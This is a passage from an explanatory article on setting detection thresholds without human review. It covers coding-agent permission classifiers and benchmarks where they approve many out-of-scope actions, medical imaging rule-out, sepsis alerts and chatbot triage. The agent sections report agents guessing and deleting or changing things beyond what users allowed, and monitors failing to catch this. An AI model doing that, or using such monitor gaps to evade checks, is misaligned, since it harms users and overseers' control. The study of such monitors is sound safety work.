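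Suppose a missed dangerous action does 1,000 units of harm. A false block does 1 unit if the agent can retry, or 100 if it ends the session and destroys several hours of work. By the rule for a detector on its own, the detector should block when the probability of danger exceeds 0.1% in the first case and 9% in the second. Retries also make correct blocks less valuable, because the agent may cause similar harm in another way. But even if that happened after a fifth of correct blocks, the threshold with retries would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

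The stricter threshold would let through much more harm. If every block ended the session, and a company wanted 90% of harmless sessions to finish, with 1,000 checked actions in each, it could accept a false-positive rate of only about 0.01%. With a d′ of 3.6, the miss rate would then rise from 17% to about 54%. The bell-curve model is least reliable at such extreme thresholds, so the 54% figure is doubtful, but the miss rate would certainly rise.

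Both companies limit retries so an agent can't keep pursuing something the user wouldn't want. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation page, Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

These limits are thresholds too, and harmless sessions can reach them. At a 0.4% false-positive rate with independent errors, fewer than one in 10,000 sessions of 1,000 checked actions would have three false blocks in a row. But if the agent responds to a false block by trying similar commands, and each has a 30% chance of being falsely blocked too, about 30% of those sessions would have three in a row. Very long harmless sessions can also reach the limit of twenty, because 5,000 checked actions would produce twenty false blocks on average. OpenAI's limit of ten in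 the last fifty reviews avoids this by ignoring older denials.

When a session reaches a limit, a user who is present can look at the blocked command and decide within a minute. In Codex, the user can also approve a denied action for one retry, although the reviewer may deny it again. When auto mode runs without a user interface, it can't ask anyone, so it ends the process. An unattended run can therefore lose a whole night's work to three false blocks that would delay a user who is present by a few minutes.

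Running unattended also changes what happens to doubtful cases below the limit. In OpenAI's example, three of the seven denials ended with a question to the user. Without a user, the agent would have to abandon those tasks or wait. A team can reduce the loss by saving the agent's progress regularly and holding its questions until morning, which makes a low blocking threshold practical. If the team raises the threshold to keep runs going, it accepts more misses when nobody is watching. If it turns approvals off, auto-review has no requests to review, and only the sandbox still restricts the agent.

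People can also review a share of the agent's actions afterwards. Researchers studying how to control untrusted AI often set a monitor's threshold by how many cases people can audit, so this method cannot determine a threshold once nobody is auditing.

### When the user hasn't said what is allowed

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates than the companies' own tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark that gives an agent 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or old branches of code. Some requests name an exact target, while others are vague. An answer key lists which items the agent may change for each request. A request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", for example, doesn't cover a colleague's job with a similar name.

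The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 actions that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode does not check. Of these, 51 were unsafe, and no change to the classifier's threshold could have stopped them. An AI model labelled each action by comparing it with the answer key. A person rechecked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44, so labelling errors are too few to explain the result.

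Of the actions it did check, the classifier blocked about 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, as one would expect from random choice. Its d′ on these tasks was about zero, so the threshold wasn't the problem here either. A different threshold would have blocked more of both kinds or fewer of both. Similarly, when the requests concerned live systems instead of test systems, misses across all 253 actions fell from 88% to 75%, but false blocks rose from 9% to 35%.

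Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. In Anthropic's test, an employee had noticed that something was wrong with each action. In AmPermBench, the command often looks ordinary, and whether it is acceptable depends only on what the user permitted. For example, deleting an old branch is harmful if it belongs to a colleague rather than the user. When neither the request nor the command shows which branches the user meant, the classifier receives the same information in both cases and has no basis for scoring them differently.

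Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation in a follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026). They ran the same 128 requests through Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The agents' permission checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the out-of-scope actions they received. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence stating the missing rules to each request and submitted the same actions to the checkers again.

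| | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, rules stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. Beno found the same pattern when examples and counterexamples clarified each rule. With the threshold still at 0.5, Jev 1.14's recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2% and its interruptions of harmless actions fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

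Yang and colleagues measured a miss rate of 54% for Claude Code on the original requests in one test and 67% in another, because the checker didn't always make the same decisions. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three rounds. So we can't tell from these numbers whether auto mode has improved since Ji and colleagues measured 70%, especially because Anthropic changed the models between the two studies.

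Using a stronger model as the checker didn't solve the problem. Misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of the 24, but the stronger model had refused to give a verdict whenever an action reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, so a team that tracked only misses would have adopted a checker that blocked most of them.

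Stating the rules also changed what the agents did. In 384 complete reruns with the rules included, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action. Agents tend to guess when requests are vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on requests of varying clarity. In 56–68% of the runs where they acted, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary. Clear instructions therefore help the checker by lowering the base rate of dangerous actions and making the remaining ones easier to recognise.

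Checkers still make mistakes when they have the rules. In one round with Codex, the checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. Whether those approvals were errors depends on the policy. A company that wants agents never to touch a colleague's files needs a rule that applies even when the risk is low. By August 2026, Anthropic had given auto mode rules like this for some actions. For example, the classifier should never approve sending private data outside the organisation, even if the user asks.

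Real users will also state their rules less completely than Yang and colleagues, who took theirs from the answer key. Sometimes there is no agreed answer. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) had three people judge whether 106 proposed changes in simulated office tasks were authorised. On 28, no clear majority said yes or no. Asking the user is better than any threshold in such cases, but it requires a user who is available to answer.

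## Medical images read without a radiologist

Radiologists work with software that scores X-rays, mammograms and other scans, but in most hospitals they still look at every image. The software can mark suspicious areas on an image that a radiologist is reading anyway, move urgent-looking images up the reading list, or replace one of two readers. It can also classify images as normal so that nobody looks at them, which radiologists call rule-out.

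The software's role determines which of its errors a person can still correct. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where the decision is made by an experienced colleague or at a meeting.

| Use | Who still reads the image | If the software misses disease | If the software flags a healthy patient |
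|---|---|---|---|
| Marking findings | All the usual readers | A reader can still find it | A reader can dismiss the mark |
| Reordering the list | All the usual readers | A reader can still find it, but later | A reader can dismiss it, though other patients wait longer |
| Replacing one of two readers | One radiologist, and an arbitrator if the two readings differ | The radiologist can flag it and the arbitrator can agree | The radiologist can disagree and the arbitrator can clear it |
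| Rule-out | Nobody, if the score is below the threshold | Nobody finds it until symptoms appear or the patient has another scan | A radiologist reads the image as usual |

Automation bias makes radiologists less likely to make some of these corrections, but only rule-out makes one of them impossible. A rule-out system acts alone on images that score below its threshold and assists a radiologist with the rest, like the cargo screener whose staff opened only the flagged items.

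Arbitration corrects many errors when software replaces one of two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews a German simulation without arbitration, in which either the software or the remaining radiologist could recall a woman for more tests. Detection stayed the same, but recalls rose from about 13% of examinations to as much as 25%.

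Their review also shows one product needing a different cut-off for each job. In a Swedish simulation, Transpara, a program that scores mammograms from 0 to 10, cleared examinations scoring 3 or below when used for rule-out, flagged those scoring 8.74 or above when used as one of two readers, and flagged those scoring 7.57 or above when used alone. The cut-off for working alone was lower than the one for working with a radiologist, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who read every case.

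### One cut-off, with and without radiologists

In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) kept the cut-off fixed while varying the role of the human readers. They ran the Transpara software on 257,671 mammograms that radiologists in southern Denmark had already read between 2014 and 2018. At one of their cut-offs, 9.57, the software alone found the same share of cancers as the first of the two radiologists. The table gives the results at that cut-off, with the false recalls calculated from the published rates and counts.

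| | Cancers found, out of 2,041 | Sensitivity | Recalls where there was no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 1,301 | 63.7% | about 5,700 |
| Software alone | 1,301 | 63.7% | about 9,000 |
| Two radiologists with arbitration | 1,509 | 73.9% | about 5,400 |
| Software and second radiologist with arbitration | 1,555 | 76.2% | about 7,000 |

A hospital that removed the second radiologist and the arbitrator but kept the cut-off at 9.57 would miss 254 more cancers and recall about 2,000 more healthy women. It might make this change if it saw only the last row and concluded that the software was better than a radiologist. Moving the cut-off can't fix both problems. Under the bell-curve model, the software alone would have to recall about 7% of healthy women to reach 76.2% sensitivity, compared with 2.7% for the software and radiologists together.

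The second reader also reduces the harm from a badly chosen cut-off. Elhakim and colleagues tried a stricter cut-off, 9.71, which matched the first radiologist's specificity instead. Raising the cut-off from 9.57 to 9.71 meant that the software missed 104 more cancers when it worked alone. Double reading missed only 33 more, because the second radiologist had flagged most of the others. A team that tested the two cut-offs with radiologists present would therefore underestimate how much the choice matters without them.

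The study's design makes its exact figures less reliable. No radiologist worked with the software. Instead, the researchers combined its scores with the second reader's original decisions. Where the two disagreed and no arbitration had taken place, they simulated an arbitrator as accurate as the real ones. Real arbitrators might do better or worse on the unfamiliar disagreements that software produces. The researchers also set both cut-offs to match the first radiologist on the same mammograms they used for testing, so the match is exact there but would be looser on other mammograms.

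A cancer counted in the reference standard if a tissue examination confirmed it at screening or before the next screening, within 24 months. Only women whom the radiologists recalled had further tests straight away, so a real cancer that the software flagged but the radiologists dismissed counted as a false alarm unless it was found within those two years. This favours the radiologists and probably exaggerates the gap between the software alone and the software with radiologists.

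Another weakness favours the software. When a cancer appeared between screenings, an earlier high score counted as a correct detection even if the software had marked the wrong part of the breast. In an earlier study of an older version, only 58% of its marks on such cancers were in the right place, even among cancers that radiologists had arguably missed. Elhakim and colleagues could not tell how far the two biases cancel out.

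The software alone had the same sensitivity as the first radiologist but found a different mix of cancers. It found 100 fewer of the cancers that the screening programme had detected than the radiologist did, and 100 more of those that appeared between screenings.

### A cut-off matched to a lone reader

The opposite mistake is to choose a cut-off by comparing the software with one radiologist and then pair the software with a radiologist. Dembrower, Salim and colleagues (2023), in *Implications for downstream workload based on calibrating an artificial intelligence detection algorithm*, calculated the effect this would have in Stockholm. They used 1,684 examinations of women with cancer and 5,024 of healthy women, weighting the healthy ones more heavily to reflect a realistic cancer rate.

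| | Sensitivity | Examinations that at least one reader called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 78.6% | 6.1% |
| Radiologist and software, with the software matched to a lone radiologist | 82.4% | 12.6% |
| Radiologist and software, with the pair matched to two radiologists | 78.6% | 7.0% |

Matching the software to a lone radiologist instead of a pair roughly doubled the number of abnormal readings. In 100,000 examinations, that would add about 5,600. At the Danish cancer rate of 0.8%, those extra readings would include about 30 cancers, or about one in 185.

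Whether 5,600 extra readings do much harm depends on who handles them. In a prospective Swedish trial that Dembrower also led, the software and one radiologist called more examinations abnormal than two radiologists did. But people discussed the abnormal readings before recalling anyone, and Diagnostic Imaging (2023) reports that the final recall rate was 4% lower than with two radiologists. Without the discussions, each extra flag would become a recall. For every 100,000 women, replacing one radiologist with the software would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions.

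If the hospital later removed the radiologist, software using the cut-off matched to the pair would find fewer cancers than one radiologist, because that cut-off is stricter than the one matched to a lone reader.

### Clearing chest X-rays

A tool that rules out disease without a radiologist needs a low threshold, because nobody corrects its misses. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) measured how many chest X-rays a commercial tool could clear at different sensitivities. The study used X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists, who didn't see the tool's output, judged 730 of the X-rays unremarkable and the other 1,231 remarkable. Unremarkable X-rays showed nothing abnormal or only minor findings from a list agreed in advance.

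| Tool's sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films wrongly cleared | Share of cleared films that were remarkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 | 6.1% |

Small reductions in sensitivity differ widely in value. Going from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more unremarkable films and adds about 11 misses, or 15 films for each miss. Going from 99.0% to 98.0% clears only 41 more films and adds about 12 misses, or roughly three films for each miss. A hospital should take the second step only if it would accept one extra missed finding to avoid reading about three unremarkable films.

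The radiologists who wrote the original reports missed 158 of the remarkable films, which gave them a sensitivity of 87.2%. To test whether the tool could safely work alone at that sensitivity, the researchers set it to match, and another radiologist graded the misses without knowing whether the tool or the original radiologists had made them. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a miss was critical if the grader would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether someone had already acted on the finding, or asked for follow-up imaging.

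| Severity of the missed finding | Tool | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The tool made as many misses as the radiologists, but nearly twice as many of its misses were critical, so the average harm from a miss, C_M, differs between the two. If a critical miss did 100 units of harm, a significant one 10 and an insignificant one 1, the tool's misses would do about 70% more harm than the radiologists'.

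Plesner's explanation is that radiologists interpret a film in light of the patient's clinical situation, while the tool analyses only the image. A radiologist may leave an old, harmless scar out of a report but look hard for a tumour in a patient who is coughing blood. In one case, a tumour looked like harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist reported it and sent the patient for a CT scan. The tool cleared the film when set to 98.0% sensitivity, but not when set to 99.0%.

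To make no more critical misses than the radiologists, the tool needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4%. At that sensitivity it missed about 57 films while the radiologists missed 158, but about a quarter of its misses were critical, compared with about one in eleven of theirs. All three rule-out settings in the first table are above 95.4%, so on these films the tool would have made fewer critical misses than the radiologists did. But the counts are small, one person did the grading, and the researchers worked out the thresholds on the same films. Plesner says a prospective trial should come before widespread use.

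### From 15% cleared to 99.8%

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays without a radiologist. The share of films cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. Such a spread says little about which software is better, because the share depends heavily on the patients:

share cleared = (1 − base rate) × specificity + base rate × miss rate.

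Four of the studies show how this works. The percentages below come from the counts in the review.

| Patients | Abnormal films | Films cleared | Abnormal films missed | Cleared films that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British hospital patients | 85% | 15.0% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| People at South Korean health check-ups | 11% | 42.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Migrants at visa centres in the United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
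| People in India, described as a general population | 0.3% | 99.8% | 33.3% | 0.1% |

The software in British hospitals cleared the fewest films because only 15% of the films there were normal, and it cleared nearly all of those. The Indian software cleared almost everything and missed a third of the abnormal films. Only one in a thousand of its cleared films was abnormal, though, which was a lower rate than in the British hospitals, where the software missed very few abnormal films. A hospital that checked only the error rate among cleared films would choose the wrong system. Judging a detector by its precision without considering the base rate is the same mistake.

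The bottom of the range should be lower still. The review gives 28.0% for an earlier Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), but that is the share of normal films that the software cleared. It cleared 130 of all 1,529 films, or 8.5%, 120 of them correctly and 10 wrongly.

Measured accuracy depends on what a study counts as normal as well as on who its patients are. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy between studies to whether patients came from hospitals or the general population. But the review's largest prospective study, from Moscow, also used the general population, and 45% of its films were abnormal, compared with 0.3% in India. Differences in health can hardly explain a gap that large, so the two studies must have used very different definitions or labelling methods.

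Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Changes expected in an elderly person with chronic lung disease, or after an operation, would be worrying in a healthy young adult. The two Danish studies suggest how much the definition can matter. In 2023, Plesner and colleagues counted a film as normal only if it showed no abnormality of any kind, and 28% qualified. In 2024, they also accepted films with minor findings, and 37% qualified. At about 99% sensitivity, AI cleared 8.5% of all films under the strict definition and 18% under the looser one. The comparison is rough because the studies used different films and reported different kinds of score.

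Vasilev and colleagues conclude that autonomous sorting is ready for clinical use, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low, find a high risk of bias in five of the 11 studies, and count only two that were prospective. They treat the Moscow study, which Vasilev led, as a benchmark for what to expect in practice. In the review's table, that study's software cleared all 315,201 normal films. No detector is likely to be that accurate, so the counts probably don't come from an independent reading of every film.

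Nash and colleagues note that Oxipit, a company that makes imaging software, received the first European approval for autonomously reporting chest X-rays with no abnormality, although UK rules still require a person to sign each report. They also warn that radiologists who read only the remaining films would see few normal ones, which could change how readily they call a film abnormal, and that trainees would get less practice in recognising a normal film. In the cost formula, ruling out films at the bottom of the range can therefore alter h and f at the top.

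### Mammograms that nobody reads

Rule-out suits screening better than hospital work because more than 99% of mammograms show no cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* estimates how many cancers would have been in the cleared group if software had cleared the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations in Norway's programme. The group included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had detected at screening (1.8%) and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, which appear between screenings (34.5%).

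The radiologists had also missed the 625 interval cancers, so leaving those mammograms unread would not have made matters worse. The loss would have been the 107 cancers that the radiologists had detected. Avoiding two readings for each of about 712,000 examinations would have saved about 1.4 million readings, or some 13,000 for each of those 107 cancers. Not all of the 107 were hard to see, since both radiologists had rated 12 of them as more than slightly suspicious.

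The closest thing to a real trial of unread mammograms took place in Córdoba, Spain, and its results appeared in March 2026. Among 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024, the Transpara software classified low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). The researchers compared this with standard double reading.

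| | Standard double reading | Low-risk examinations cleared by software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' workload | – | 63.6% lower |

Detection rose by a net 1 per 1,000 even though radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. But the radiologists also had the software's help with that third, and the gains from that help could hide some cancers missed among the cleared examinations. All of the increase came from ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds up a three-dimensional image, detection and recall stayed about the same.

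Every examination in the trial also had standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an account by ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara. This protected the women and gave the researchers labels that a rule-out system in routine use would not produce for the examinations it cleared. But the radiologists weren't working in the conditions that rule-out would create. If the software removes nearly two thirds of examinations and very few of those contain cancer, the rate of detected cancer among the rest rises from about 7 to about 20 per 1,000, and readers may behave differently at the higher rate.

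Other recent trials reduce the number of readers without removing them all. In the AI group of a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, one radiologist read examinations with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. Interval cancers include those that every reader overlooked, so their rate is better evidence about misses than a detection rate is. The result supports replacing two readers with one, but it is little evidence about removing the remaining reader. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a national trial in which, for some participants, one radiologist still reads examinations that the software rates as low to medium risk.

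*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. The later Córdoba results strengthen the case for rule-out, but only for the lowest-scoring examinations and with a safety net.

### A device designed to work alone

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, was intended from the start to work without a specialist. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends referral to an eye specialist if it detects more than mild disease, or another test in 12 months if it doesn't.

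The developers fixed the software and its targets before the main trial, whereas the Danish researchers chose their cut-offs on the images they were testing. The targets were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%, which together require a d′ of about 2.0 on the equal-width bell-curve model. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues published the results of the trial, which had 900 participants at ten US primary care sites, in 2018. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could still be below the target. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the device the same year.

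IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87.2% would be far too low for clearing hospital X-rays, although it happens to equal that of the Danish radiologists' reports. It is easier to defend in diabetic eye screening because the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should have another test within a year. Many people with diabetes also miss their recommended eye examinations, so the device often checks patients who would otherwise go unexamined. Everyone it flags goes to a specialist, who corrects the false positives, so although the device is autonomous, only its misses go uncorrected, as in rule-out.

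The device checks the quality of each photograph first. If it can't read one, it prompts the operator to try again, if necessary after eye drops to widen the pupils. If that fails, the patient goes to a specialist. Retrospective studies can leave such cases out. Elhakim and colleagues excluded 5.3% of their mammograms, some because of poor or missing images and others because of incomplete follow-up.

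In the IDx-DR trial, the software gave a result for 96.1% of participants who had a reference diagnosis. Suppose the 3.9% whose images it couldn't read were as likely to have the disease as everyone else. If a clinic treated them as negative, sensitivity among all patients would fall from 87.2% to about 84%, below the target. If it referred them all, sensitivity would be about 88% and specificity about 87%, both still meeting their targets.

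## Patient triage and clinical alerts without a clinician

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage sends a patient to less urgent care than they need, and over-triage to more urgent care than they need. Triage has several levels, so a system that scores urgency needs a threshold between each level and the next.

A nurse or doctor normally corrects both kinds of error by getting more information. They ask about symptoms the patient didn't mention, examine the patient and look again later. They can do some of this by telephone. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* describes a test of the online symptom checker of NHS 111, a British health advice service, on a written case of acute glaucoma, an eye emergency. The checker failed to send the patient to an emergency department, but it recommended a call with a nurse, who could still have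 done so.

### Sepsis alerts

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US medical records company, sells a sepsis model that scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score passes the hospital's threshold, staff get an alert and decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics. They also care for patients who don't trigger alerts, so they can notice sepsis that the model misses.

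Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version after its release in 2018, but outside researchers, including a team that published in 2021, found that it often did poorly at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, and guessing would give 0.5. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise after the doctor had begun treating it.

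Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
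|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The new version performed better than the old one everywhere, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests. But staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours.

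These results justify using the model to prompt a clinician's review, but not to replace it. At Michigan's rates, 10,000 patients would include about 410 with sepsis, and the model would flag 246 of them along with about 1,630 patients without it. A hospital that gave antibiotics automatically would treat all 1,876. If it instead stopped monitoring patients without an alert, it would miss the other 164 sepsis cases. The lack of an alert lowers a patient's risk of sepsis only from about 4% to 2%.

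A lower threshold would catch more cases but cause many more false alarms. Under the bell-curve model, reaching 95% sensitivity would mean flagging about two thirds of Michigan's patients without sepsis and more than a third of MetroHealth's.

Even the 60% figure leaves out some of the patients who most need a clinician. The model isn't reliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity there to about 42%.

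Automatically clearing low-scoring patients would also make the records that hospitals use to check the model less reliable. The study counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians stopped looking at low-scoring patients, they would order fewer of both, and some cases the model missed would not be counted.

### ChatGPT Health

Chatbots give triage advice directly to patients. More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, partly to advise people how urgently to see a clinician. ChatGPT Health has no clinician to take over difficult cases, unlike the systems in Utah's prescribing pilot.

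*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested the tool within days of its launch. Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers ran each of the 60 cases in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had offered misleading reassurance or alarm. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

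Among cases with a single correct triage level, it under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time advising care within 24–48 hours. For patients who could have stayed at home, it recommended too high a level of care in 83 of 128 responses (65%), mostly by one level and never the emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses came from four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling the two tests would reduce the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both figures depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither is a general rate for emergencies.

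OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. The journal's referees had raised similar concerns, according to the *Peer Review File* (2026). One objected that real patients don't write such prompts or ask for a choice from a fixed list. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their cases were complete and clear, so the chatbot was unlikely to do better with real users' incomplete descriptions. But their prompt told the chatbot not to ask questions, and in a real conversation a good question might bring out a symptom the user had left out. Scripted cases could therefore make the chatbot look better or worse than it is.

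In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six other models and varied the format. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases.

| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, with a free answer | 50% |
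| Rewritten in a patient's words, with a one-letter answer | 21% |

Every free answer that counted as under-triage fell into the 24–48 hour category, although many told the patient to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. A physician who reviewed a sample of these answers considered them safe.

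Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and only one physician did the review. Still, their results make it hard to treat 52% as an estimate of how often the product fails in ordinary use. They also show how a chatbot can leave the final triage decision to the patient. "Go if your glucose is high" is good advice for someone who has a meter, reads it correctly and acts on the result. Researchers would need to study real users to find out how often people do all three, but they could at least use scripted conversations to test whether the chatbot asks the right questions.

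### Newer models and their thresholds

Newer models seem to miss fewer emergencies but send more people to hospital unnecessarily. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used Ramaswamy's cases to separate a model's judgement of risk from its threshold. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to the emergency department. By default, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94–100% of emergencies and sent 12–28% of other patients there.

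All the models ranked patients well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, including GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated threshold. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because lowering it would normally produce more false alarms. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have caught at the same false-alarm rate.

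The pattern is similar in psychiatry. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 written cases. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency cases (5.5%), and 763 of their 786 errors at all levels were over-triage. The chatbots ranked the cases about equally well and differed mainly in their thresholds. Each case arrived as one complete message, so the test doesn't show how they handle a patient who leaves something out.

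### When the user is the only backstop

Patients often consult a chatbot because they don't know how serious their symptoms are, so they are poorly placed to spot its mistakes. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, a chatbot for physicians, under-triaged 25% of Ramaswamy's emergency cases when it had only symptoms and history, but none when it also had objective findings. Most people at home can't supply blood test results, and they may leave out a decisive symptom because they don't know it matters unless someone asks.

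False reassurance can leave a patient worse off than no advice. Suppose 70% of people having an emergency would go to hospital unprompted, 95% would go if a chatbot told them to, and 30% would go if it told them to wait. The chatbot would then increase the number who go only if it recognised at least 62% of emergencies. If it recognised 48%, about 61% of people would go, fewer than without it. In the cost formula, u is therefore 30% here, not 70%.

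Over-triage moves costs to other organisations. If 2% of 100,000 users have an emergency and the chatbot sends 12–28% of the rest to hospital, about 12,000 to 27,000 people could arrive who don't need emergency care, along with at most 2,000 who do. A nurse on a telephone line could redirect many of them before they left home. Without that nurse, the emergency department has to assess them, and patients with real emergencies may wait longer. The chatbot's owner doesn't pay for those visits, so it has little financial reason to raise the threshold. Users who make several needless trips may also start to ignore the advice, as the cry-wolf effect predicts.

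### Three levels, two thresholds

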